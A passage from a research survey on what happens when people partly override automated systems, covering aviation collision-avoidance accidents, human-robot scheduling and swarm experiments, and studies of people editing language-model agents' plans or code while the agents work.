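A plan can also fail when one person overrides half of it and another carries out the rest. Airliners have a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft are in danger of colliding, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Neither instruction is safe if the other aircraft moves the same way.

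On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the automated collision avoidance system on board the aircraft (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction, and the 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

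The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed. The order to descend would have taken the Tupolev below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level, although it came too late to guarantee the required distance between them. The order became fatal because the 757 was descending too. Germany's accident investigators named two immediate causes in their 2004 report: the controller failed to notice the danger in time, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS instruction to climb. The second finding suggests that following both halves of the TCAS plan would have kept the aircraft apart. The investigators also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS, so the crew's choice was not simply disobedience.

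A similar conflict had occurred over Japan in January 2001. A controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend, but gave the order to a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 instead. The 747's captain followed it and kept descending despite a later TCAS instruction to climb, while the DC-10's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots saw each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre injured about a hundred people. The controller's order was itself a mistake in this case, whereas most of the harm at Überlingen came from combining two plans, either of which could have prevented the collision.

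### What changed afterwards

Airbus had a fix for the A300 before the Nagoya accident. In June 1993, it issued instructions for modifying the flight control computers so that, in go-around mode above 400 feet, the autopilot would disconnect when a pilot pushed or pulled the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. The autopilot already did this in most other modes. Airbus classed the change as recommended, and China Airlines put it off until the computers needed repair. After the accident, the French authorities made the change compulsory within 24 months, and the FAA gave operators 60 days.

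Disconnecting the autopilot when the pilot pushes hard enough turns a partial override into a complete one. The pilot then flies the whole aircraft by hand, and the autopilot stops moving the stabiliser the other way. The NTSB objected that the modification did not cover altitudes below 400 feet, where the stabiliser might still have time to reach its limit before landing. It noted that Boeing and Douglas aircraft had several ways to disconnect the autopilot at any altitude, and warnings that the stabiliser was moving.

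The Asiana crash shows that it is not enough for automation to give up control when a pilot overrides it. The autothrottle stopped working against the pilot, but it also stopped holding the speed, and nobody in the cockpit knew. The NTSB later identified a need for, among other things, a simpler design, better training and a low-speed alert for landings that accounts for the aircraft's height and its engines' response time. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

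After the two TCAS cases, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in 2003 so that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Because both crews have the same rule, one should no longer follow TCAS while the other follows the controller, but a crew can still disobey. A later version of the software, TCAS 7.1, is better at recognising when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending because one crew is not complying. It can then reverse the other crew's instruction, for example from "descend" to "climb". European rules required this version from December 2015.

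Reversal logic is the aviation remedy closest to the shop's catch-up copy, because it leaves the override in place and changes the rest of the plan to suit it. Disconnection under force and the priority rule both prevent a mixture of human and automatic control. Woods and Sarter criticise designs that let people only leave everything to the machine or take over completely. In the first case the machine does the job without the person's knowledge, and in the second the person takes over a worsening situation without the machine's help. Their criticism is fair for a long flight or a complicated task, but a pilot at a few hundred feet, with only seconds to act, has little time to work out how to share control with the autopilot. Full disconnection is easier to defend there.

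### The overrides that nobody investigates

Accident reports cannot show how often overriding does harm. Investigators examine crashes and near-crashes, but when a pilot corrects an autopilot and lands normally, there is seldom any record outside the airline. Even if every crash in a set of reports involved a partial override, nearly all partial overrides could still be safe.

Evidence from outside accident files suggests that most partial overrides are harmless. Woods and Sarter report that breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation happen occasionally in ordinary flying and usually have no significant consequences. They credit the pilots' skill and the fact that several things must go wrong together to endanger an aircraft. The FAA's case study describes three earlier incidents in which crews of Airbus A300s and A310s pushed against a connected autopilot. All three crews recovered,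 including the one at Moscow. An accident rate can't be calculated from three recoveries and one crash, because nobody knows how many milder cases went unreported.

Some takeovers clearly help. Airbus describes an A320-family aircraft whose guidance failed to enter go-around mode when the crew abandoned a landing. The aircraft flew too fast, reaching 312 knots at 600 feet. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the nose up, climbed to 3,000 feet and re-engaged it. The crew landed safely on their second approach. Without the takeover, the aircraft would have stayed fast and low, so not intervening would have been worse.

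Simulator studies avoid the selection problem because researchers put every pilot through the same situation and record successes as well as failures. In the 737 study, the figure of 16 pilots out of 20 therefore measures how common a gap in knowledge was among the participants, but not how often that gap leads to an accident, since few takeoffs end at 40 knots. Hollister (1998) describes earlier simulator trials in which some crews had difficulty breaking off an approach with the autopilot connected. The FAA followed up with studies of the Boeing 747-400 and the Airbus A320.

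Pilots also err by stepping in too late or not at all. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran complete simulated flights on the A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. They still saw mode errors and automation surprises, and they saw more opportunities than on earlier aircraft for pilots to delay or miss an intervention when the automation was doing something undesirable. They suggest the cause may be the A320's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its systems. Those links also make it harder for a pilot to know what else an override will change.

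## What have experiments with people and robots measured?

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who study shared control can run the same job with and without a person's changes. Their results depend heavily on how the robot uses those changes. The team may lose only a minute or two if the robot replans around them, but averaging them with the robot's own commands can cause a collision even when both choices were safe.

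### Choosing part of a robot's schedule

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people each build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The parts came in eight kits. A worker had to fetch each kit from one of two stations and check its contents before anyone could build it. The robot could only fetch, and took two minutes per kit. The participant and the assistant, who was one of the experimenters, could both fetch and build. Only one worker could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

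Each participant did the job three times, each time with a different division of authority over which worker did which task. The robot's scheduling program always decided the order of the tasks. The times are averages in seconds, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

| Who allocated the tasks | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| The participant chose their own tasks, the robot allocated the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
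| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

Partial control took 122 seconds longer than leaving everything to the robot. Scheduling accounted for 78 of the extra seconds, mostly while the person was deciding, and slower assembly accounted for the other 44. Both differences were statistically significant.

The slower assembly did not come from a broken plan. The program knew the participant's choices before it ordered the tasks, so no later step relied on something the participant had changed, and there was little or no interaction loss. The participant had simply left the program fewer schedules to choose from. If S is the set of all workable schedules and C is the subset that fits the person's choices, then

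shortest time in C ≥ shortest time in S.

The program isn't guaranteed to find the best schedule, so a restriction might occasionally lead it to a better one. A restriction can also help when the person knows something the program's model leaves out. Gombolay and colleagues cite research on aircraft carrier decks in which experienced operators, using rules of thumb, sometimes made better plans than an optimisation algorithm.

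Participants who chose only their own tasks tended to overload themselves, taking on 12 percent more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long others need. This tendency does not seem to be fixed. In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to schedule, while the same program did the real work. Participants who chose their own tasks then took on about 11 percent less than the program would have given them, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

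Partial control was better than full human control, mainly because scheduling took people about a third as long. The 18-second difference in assembly time is small compared with the variation between participants, and Gombolay and colleagues report no test of it. In their second experiment, teams finished significantly faster under partial control than under full human control. Gombolay and colleagues also cite a study of robots for soldiers with the opposite result, in which operators did worse with partly autonomous ground vehicles than when they drove the vehicles by remote control.

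The researchers had expected people to like partial control best, but participants preferred to let the robot allocate everything. One participant who disagreed wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." The participants were mostly students and young professionals whose jobs the robot did not threaten, so factory workers might answer differently.

With practice, average assembly time fell from 585 seconds on a participant's first run to 519 on the third, a larger change than any difference between the three arrangements of authority. The experimenters varied the order of the arrangements to keep practice from distorting the comparison, but each participant scheduled for the whole team only once and might have become much quicker with experience.

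All the choices came before assembly started. Someone who overrides a schedule halfway through leaves the program less to rearrange, because some kits are already built and others are approaching their ten-minute limit. The 44 seconds are therefore a poor estimate of the delay a late override would cause.

### Commands that come too soon

When a person steps in repeatedly, the time they spend deciding adds up. If they replan too often, the extra work may slow the whole team, and the robots may keep switching between plans instead of finishing one.

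Frequent commands can do harm even when they take the person no effort. In a robot swarm, many simple robots follow local rules, such as matching their neighbours' direction, and the group's behaviour emerges from these rules. A swarm needs time to settle after each command. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where the operator gets a better result by waiting before sending the next command.

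Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. Suppose an operator decides that a moving swarm should go to a new goal. Let T(w) be the time from that decision until the swarm reaches the new goal, if the operator waits w seconds before sending the command. The swarm's state at the moment of the decision is neglect benevolent if

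T(w) < T(0) for some w > 0.

A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. The definition also works with measures of performance other than time.

An invented example with a single robot shows how waiting to give a command can save time. The robot is 16 metres from its goal and halves the remaining distance every second. The operator now wants it to stop 4 metres short of the goal. Once it receives the new command, the robot will instead halve its distance to the new stopping point every second. It counts as arrived when it has the command and is within a metre of that point.

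| Command sent after | Distance to the new point at that moment | Arrival after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 12 m | 3.6 seconds |
| 1 second | 4 m | 3 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 0 m | 2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 2 m, on the far side | 4 seconds |

The robot moves faster the further it is from its goal. Its old goal lies in the same direction as the new one but further away, so for the first two seconds the old command moves it towards the new goal faster than the new command would. After that it overshoots the new goal and has to come back.

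The same thing happens in larger systems. Katia Sycara, one of the researchers on the 2014 paper, says they proved it for all stable linear time-invariant systems, a standard class in control engineering that includes the robot in the example. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) shows a simulated swarm changing formation. The best time for the new command was 20.6 seconds into the run, and 10.0 seconds was too early. In another of her examples, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command came later.

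These results compare an early command with a later one, not an intervention with none. In the example, the robot would never have stopped at the new point without a command, so even the worst-timed command was better than no command. An early command is worse than none when it does lasting damage, for instance if it splits a swarm that would otherwise have completed a useful task.

The best moment to send a command is hard to work out during a mission. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, notes that the exact method requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle after commands sent at many different times. As a practical substitute, it suggests estimating the moment from the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are following the intended direction, and how well they are keeping together.

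In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) looked for the effect in people's behaviour. Twenty-one participants each guided 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. Each time a participant sent a new direction, every robot received it with a random error in the angle, which the robots then corrected by repeatedly averaging their directions with those of their neighbours.

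Each participant worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In the other two, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the robots' positions took ten seconds to reach the screen, so participants saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. One of the delayed conditions also had a display that predicted the robots' positions.

| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
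|---|---|---|---|
| Commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectedness is a mathematical measure of how strongly the robots' network of neighbours holds together. With the delay, participants had to wait and sent about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. But the participants also found fewer targets, so the more cohesive swarm did not produce a better result overall. The delay also gave them outdated information, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of that from the effect of waiting. With the predictive display, they found nearly as many targets as without any delay. A cleaner test would show people the swarm's current positions but vary how long they must wait between commands.

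People can learn to wait for the right moment. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, by Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), participants gave commands to a swarm that was changing from one shape to another. They learned to time their commands close to the calculated best time, and displays that made the swarm's progress easier to see could help. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, but Thome (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated the principle with real TurtleBots, small wheeled robots that moved from a square into a line.

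### Averaging two safe commands

When a person and a robot steer together, the simplest way to combine their commands is to average them. In the scheme that *Assistive Teleoperation* describes, the user gives a command U. The robot predicts what the user wants to do and computes its own command P for doing it. It then carries out the blend

(1 − α)U + αP,

where α is the robot's share of the control, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

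Suppose a robot at the point (0, 0) has to pass a wall four metres ahead, which runs from (−1, 4) to (1, 4). For simplicity, treat the robot as a point. The user steers right with the command (0.5, 1), which means half a metre sideways and one metre forward each second. After four seconds this would take the robot to (2, 4), a metre clear of the wall. The robot's software expects the user to go left and computes (−0.5, 1), which would take it to (−2, 4), also a metre clear. If each command gets half the weight, the blend is

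½(0.5, 1) + ½(−0.5, 1) = (0, 1),

and the robot drives straight into the middle of the wall at (0, 4).

With other weights, the robot reaches the line of the wall at x = 2 − 4α, so it hits the wall whenever α is between ¼ and ¾. It is safe if either the user or the software has more than three quarters of the control. An equal share sends it into the middle of the wall. As in the table of 8s and 3s, the choices work if both go right or both go left, but fail if they are mixed.

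Real controllers recalculate many times a second, so the software may recognise in time that the user wants to go right. But if neither the user nor the software changes course and both steer equally hard, every new average will still point at the wall.

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which proposes a newer method of shared control, credits this observation to Peter Trautman's 2015 work. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual method of sharing control in smart wheelchairs. That method adds the user's and the planner's velocities in fixed proportions. They implemented a practical form of Trautman's alternative and tested it in simulation.

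Trautman's method pairs each thing the user may intend with each path the robot could take, and picks the best pair instead of averaging two separate decisions. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the software estimates from the joystick a 0.7 probability that the user wants to go right and a 0.3 probability that the user wants to go left. On its own criteria, such as distance and smoothness, it rates the right-hand path at 0.4, the left-hand path at 0.6, and any path through the wall at 0. It scores each pair by multiplying the probability by the rating, then by 1 if the user and the robot would go the same way or by 0.1 if they would not.

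| User intends | Robot goes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.7 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.28 |
| Left | Left | 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.18 |
| Right | Left | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042 |
| Left | Right | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012 |

The robot goes right, even though it would have gone left on its own. It never takes the straight path, because that path scores zero whatever the user intends. This protection depends on how good the software's map and its list of possible intentions are. If the user wants to stop beside the wall and the list includes only ways past it, the robot will choose a safe path that the user does not want.

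### Steering a swarm compared with leaving it alone

Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, compared partial human control of a swarm with no human control. They modelled their 100 simulated robots on honeybees looking for a nest. The robots explore, return to a central hub and advertise the sites they find, until enough of them favour the same one. Without human control, the swarm chose the best site in 34 percent of 300 runs, in surroundings designed to be difficult for it.

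Thirty-six people then each guided the swarm through three runs. They placed beacons on a map to attract robots to chosen spots, but the robots still made the final choice. The map was accurate in one run, left out the best site in another, and gave the wrong quality for most or all of the sites in the other. One group of 12 could place up to eight beacons at once, and another could place only one at a time. A third group could also place only one at a time, but a filter limited how many robots it could send out before others came back.

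| Group | Best site chosen |
|---|---|
| No person | 34% |
| Up to eight beacons | 69% |
| One beacon | 61% |
| One beacon with the filter | 50% |

All three groups did better than the swarm alone, although Ashcraft and colleagues did not test those differences for statistical significance. One reason partial intervention helped here is that people could recognise patterns in the surroundings that the robots could not.

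Before the study with people, Ashcraft and colleagues tested a program as the operator. It kept placing beacons on whichever site looked best on the original map, whatever the robots reported. With an accurate map, the swarm nearly always chose the best site. With a flawed map and no filter, it chose the best site in one of 120 runs, far less often than it did with no operator. With the filter, it did so in 18 of 60 runs, close to the result with no operator.

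In another simulation, traps that destroyed robots surrounded the best site, and the simulated operator didn't know about them. With a weak beacon, which attracted only robots that were already exploring, the swarm lost at most 21 percent of its robots. With a stronger one, which also called robots out of the hub, it lost at least 80 percent, leaving too few to settle on any site, including the safe ones it might have chosen without help.

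Real people adhered less rigidly to wrong information than the program did. With eight beacons and wrong information about site quality, they found the best site in 11 of 12 runs because they used the extra beacons to explore and check the map. The filter had protected the swarm from the program, but it hindered people. When the robots split between two similar sites, people with the filter often had too little influence to break the tie.

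More influence also gave people more opportunity to interfere. With eight beacons and an accurate map, they got the best site in six runs out of 12, and in four the swarm did not settle on any site before time ran out. With one beacon and the same map, the swarm settled every time and chose the best site in 11 runs out of 12, though with so few runs that difference was not statistically significant. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people could prevent agreement by placing beacons continually, which kept sending robots away from choosing a site.

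## What happens when people edit a language-model agent's plan?

A language-model agent often writes its plan as a list of steps in plain English, so almost anyone can edit it before the agent starts. In an experiment with 248 people, editing improved results on a task whose plan was faulty but worsened them on a task whose plan was already right. Other experiments, in which researchers or models changed the plans, help explain the harm. A model may not adjust the steps that depend on a changed step, and a plan with a missing step can be worse than no plan.

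### Six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave online participants an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The tasks ran in a simulation, so no real money was involved. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan of numbered main steps with details under each, then turned each main step into exactly one action, such as booking a flight.

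The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. The first group could edit the plan before the assistant started, by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. The second could not edit the plan but saw each action before the assistant took it, and could approve, comment on or replace it. The third could do both. The fourth, the no-intervention baseline, only received the assistant's plan and results. The table gives the share of correct results.

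| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Plan only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Faulty | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Credit card debt | Faulty | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Television repair | Faulty | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Alarm | Correct | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Flights | Correct | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
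| Average | | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The averages did not differ significantly. Access to the plan had significant effects on two tasks, the alarm and the currency trades, but in opposite directions.

In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should go off at 8:00 in the evening. The assistant planned to set the weekday alarm, cancel Thursday's and set a new one for Thursday evening. The plan needed no changes, but people who could edit it got worse results than people who couldn't.

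The currency task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The assistant had put both trades under one main step. Since each main step became one action, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two would have fixed this, but people who only supervised the execution always failed because they could not add a step once the run had started.

Even with access to the plan, few people got the trades right. The faulty plans looked convincing. Among participants who could not edit them, only 3 to 21 percent distrusted any given plan. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

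For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but during execution the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request and then booked hotels to fit it. Supervising the execution significantly improved the results, though most people still missed the error. Those who caught it could correct the itinerary before the assistant booked hotels, so the bookings could match the corrected version.

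### A bad edit or an interaction loss?

An edit could have spoiled the alarm plan in two ways. Deleting the step that cancels Thursday's alarm would simply be a mistake, because the alarm would still ring that morning. Changing the first step to set the alarm only on the other four days would be a sensible simplification. But if the editor left the second step in place, the assistant would try to cancel an alarm that doesn't exist. This would be an interaction loss, because removing the second step as well would have produced a shorter plan that worked.

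Of the 121 people who could edit plans in He and colleagues' study, 104 changed at least one. Across all tasks, they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. The appendix prints the original plans and the corrections that the faulty ones needed, but the paper doesn't report what people did to each plan, so their edits to the alarm plan are unknown.

The researchers graded the edited plans on a scale from 1 to 5. The alarm plan started at 5 and, after editing, averaged 4.3 in the group that only edited and 4.8 in the group that also supervised the execution. Among plans whose grade had not fallen, accuracy on the alarm task was 0.94 in the first group and 0.88 in the second, almost the same as without editing. The harm therefore came with edits that lowered the plan's grade.

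This makes a hidden interaction, where every step reads well but the run fails, unlikely. A visible one is still possible, because the grade covers the whole edited plan, and a leftover instruction to cancel a missing alarm could lower it just as a deleted step would. Plain mistakes seem more likely, given how often people deleted steps. Some participants found the plans too detailed and may have cut details that the assistant needed. Others asked for an undo button, which the system lacked. The researchers' public *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025) might allow a closer look.

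The accuracy figures are dated. Even with a plan that earned the top grade, the assistant failed in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it got the details of an action wrong or produced no valid action. Newer models also write better plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, three models wrote 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and 16 that the software could not read, while GPT-5-mini wrote five faulty ones. With a better planner, people checking for errors will more often see a plan like the alarm plan, which editing could only damage. They will still have reason to edit a sound plan when they know something the model doesn't or have changed their minds about what they want.

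### Rewriting one part or the whole plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* also introduces AMBIPOM, a prototype that shows a plan as a graph. Each box is a step, and each arrow shows one step passing its result to another. Users can change the boxes and arrows by hand, or ask a language model to rewrite the whole plan. They can also select a few boxes and have the model rewrite, merge or split only those. For a local rewrite, the model receives only the selected boxes and their connections to the rest of the plan, and must leave those connections unchanged.

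Thirteen people from one industrial research lab used AMBIPOM to correct plans for answering questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Each answered four questions with the full system and four with a simpler version that offered only basic hand edits and whole-plan rewriting. They got 37 of 52 answers right with the simpler version and 33 of 52 with the full one, a difference too small to show that either was better. The study had no group that left the plans alone, so it also doesn't show whether editing them was better than not editing them.

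Asking the model to rewrite the whole plan took participants in the study little effort, but one compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would wreck the plan. Editing by hand gave people more control but took more work. Most combined the two, asking the model for a broad change, fixing details by hand and running the plan again. Ten of the 13 participants checked the plan before running it, and the other three ran it first to see what failed. As people tired, they increasingly accepted plausible results without checking them.

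A separate experiment, with no human participants, suggests that the fear that rewriting a whole plan would alter unrelated steps was exaggerated. The researchers took correct plans, broke each in a known way and gave GPT-4o instructions for the repair. When it rewrote the whole plan, it left an average of at least 97 percent of the unrelated steps unchanged for every type of repair. They also ran the repaired plans for 50 arithmetic problems. The table shows how often these plans gave the right answer, excluding repairs that the software could not fit back into the plan.

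| Repair | Whole plan rewritten | Only part rewritten, rest visible | Only part rewritten, rest hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 38% | 13% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 72% | 80% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 40% | 2% |

Local rewriting worked well when the change was local, such as rewording a step. It usually failed when the plan needed a new step, which helps only if another step uses its result. The gap between 86 and 13 percent looks much like an interaction loss, because the intended change was the same and only the treatment of the rest of the plan differed.

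Other factors affect this measure, however. When the model was allowed to change the connections around the selected boxes while the rest of the plan stayed hidden, average accuracy over the five repairs fell from 55 percent to 19 percent. Some of the failures must therefore come from the model's mistakes in fitting the pieces together. The instructions also differed, identifying steps by number for whole-plan rewriting but referring only to the selected part for local rewriting.

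A model that sees the whole document can still miss changes that an edit makes necessary. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested six models on documents such as itineraries, invoices and project schedules, with up to about a hundred entries each. A simulated user asked for one local change, and the model had to make every other change that followed from it and no others. With the full document and the conversation that produced it, the models got this exactly right in 68 to 93 percent of cases. In most of their errors, they left out a necessary change.

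The conversation mattered because some dependencies appeared only there. Qwen3.5-122b scored 82 percent with the document alone and 90 percent when it also had the conversation. People who ask the model for a change instead of making it themselves should therefore still check that it has adapted the rest of the document.

### Missing steps and extra steps

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined what a change to the plan does to an agent that repairs software. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit code, with four models and eight plan variations. The standard plan has four phases:

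1. Find the code responsible for the bug.
2. Reproduce the bug by writing a test that the faulty code fails.
3. Change the code.
4. Check the repair by running that test and writing new ones.

In the other variations, the researchers removed the plan, left out phase 2 or phase 4, added tests or a final summary, moved phase 2 after phase 3, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

All four models fixed fewer bugs with no plan than with the standard plan, but overall, a plan with a missing phase did more harm than no plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues explain this by the habits that models acquire in training. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug anyway. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, they reproduced the bug less consistently, as if the omission were an instruction to skip that phase. Other models had no such habit to make up for the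 missing phase.

The phases also depend on one another. Deleting phase 2 removes the test that phase 4 uses. GPT-5 mini did much worse without phase 4, which it relied on to catch wrong repairs before submitting them.

Adding a useful step could hurt too. In one variation, the agent had to run the software's existing tests before looking for the bug and again at the end. DeepSeek-V3 then fixed noticeably fewer bugs. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suggest that the long test output distracted it from finding the bug and led it to work on setting up the tests instead. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests without being asked, and their results barely fell. Adding a summary at the end made little difference to three of the four models, since there was no later work for it to disrupt.

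Under several altered plans, the fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote its commands in the wrong format and gave up early, including in 349 runs of the plan without phase 2. Some of the apparent harm from poor plans therefore comes from one model's errors in using its tools.

Each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it worked without the standard plan, though many of these differences were due to chance. In the cases where the model still failed when the researchers repeated the standard runs, the agent following the plan had typically written an incorrect test in phase 2 and then kept changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Deleting a step can therefore help when the agent does that step badly and later steps rely on the result.

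An edit may also have no effect because the agent doesn't follow its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a plan and could see it as they worked, but nothing forced them to follow it. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 carried out all the steps in order in 39 percent of runs when the plan had four or five steps, and in 6 percent when it had more than ten. In a long plan, the agent may act on a person's edit and ignore the steps meant to go with it. Software can enforce the plan, as the assistant in the alarm experiment did by turning each main step into an action, but it will then carry out people's mistakes as well as their improvements.

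### Before the run or during it

Most of these results concern changes made before the agent starts. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people could edit the plan only before execution. Those who supervised the execution could change individual actions but not the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues also fixed each plan in advance, and the reminders they added during some runs only repeated the plan. Every model that received the reminders fixed more bugs. Kikuta tested changes to finished documents that no agent then carried out.

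AMBIPOM's users could run one step, look at the result and change the plan before running the next. The experiment with deliberately broken plans did not test this kind of editing, because the model made every repair before the run.

*Cocoa* (2024) describes another tool that lets people alternate between editing a plan and carrying it out with an agent. In a lab study, participants accepted most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged. They edited 28 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted only four. In the alarm experiment, by contrast, deletion was the most common use of the editing buttons. The study compared Cocoa with a tool that people steered with prompts, so it does not show how the agent would have done alone.

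An edit to the plan can conflict with what the agent has already done, unless it is made before the run starts. If someone changes the itinerary when the agent is halfway through planning a trip, the agent may already have booked hotels for the old one.

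## What happens when people change the task or the files while an agent is working?

In tests on software repairs, small mistaken edits made to the code during a run lowered nine models' success rates by an average of 7.7 percentage points, mostly because the agents left the mistakes in place. In tests on websites, new instructions sent partway through saved many more tasks than they spoiled, although the comparison was biased in favour of interrupting. Most programming agents did much worse when a user revealed the requirements in conversation than when they received all the requirements at the start.

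### How often people edit the same files as an agent

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with AI agents on public software projects. A logging tool recorded whether the programmer or the agent wrote each line that the programmer committed (saved to the project's permanent history). The agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed lines in 41.1 percent of sessions, and the programmer and agent both contributed in 33.9 percent. In the other 25.0 percent, the programmer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code.

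Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) calculate from the same data that 59.0 percent of sessions contain changes by the user (*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*). That is almost exactly the sum of 33.9 and 25.0 percent, so it probably includes code that people wrote before the agent started or after it finished. The figure doesn't measure how often people edit files while an agent is working.

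Most corrections come between turns. In the Claude Code sessions, people interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns but objected to its finished work in 45.7 percent. Many interruptions came early. The action that ends Claude Code's planning phase made up 0.1 percent of the agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7 percent of interruptions. At that point the agent has a plan but hasn't changed any code, so a correction has little to conflict with. These programmers had all chosen to publish their logs, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from a single project, so other people may work differently.

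### Edits designed to conflict with a repair

Tan and colleagues built SWE-Touch, a benchmark in which a simulated user changes the code during a repair. They know of no earlier coding benchmark in which the user does this. They mention two related benchmarks from 2025: SyncMind, on agents whose knowledge of a project has fallen out of date, and tau2-bench, in which the user can also act in the agent's environment.

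The main experiment used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Each task comes with tests that fail until the agent fixes the fault, and others that must keep passing. The researchers prepared and inserted the edits as follows:

1. Three models attempted each repair, and the researchers found the lines of code that their runs had in common.
2. A separate agent wrote a small edit near those lines, of the kind that a confident but mistaken programmer might make. The average edit changed seven lines.
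3. The researchers checked the edit against a known correct repair, called the reference repair.
4. Whenever the tested agent read or changed that part of the code, the software inserted the edit, up to three times. Each time, another model wrote a message from the supposed user, who defended the edit more firmly as the run went on.

The check in step 3 required these test results:

| | Without the edit | With the edit |
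|---|---|---|
| Without the reference repair | Fail | Fail |
| With the reference repair | Pass | Fail |

To succeed, the agent therefore has to notice the conflict and remove the edit, change it or work around it. It can't just accept the edit as the solution, or add the reference repair and ignore the edit. Of the 192 edits, 150 passed the whole check. For the other 42, the reference repair no longer fitted the altered file, so the researchers could not test the combination. The remaining eight tasks had no suitable edit, and the agent received only messages.

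Each model attempted every task three times alone and three times with the edits. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Alone | With edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
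| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
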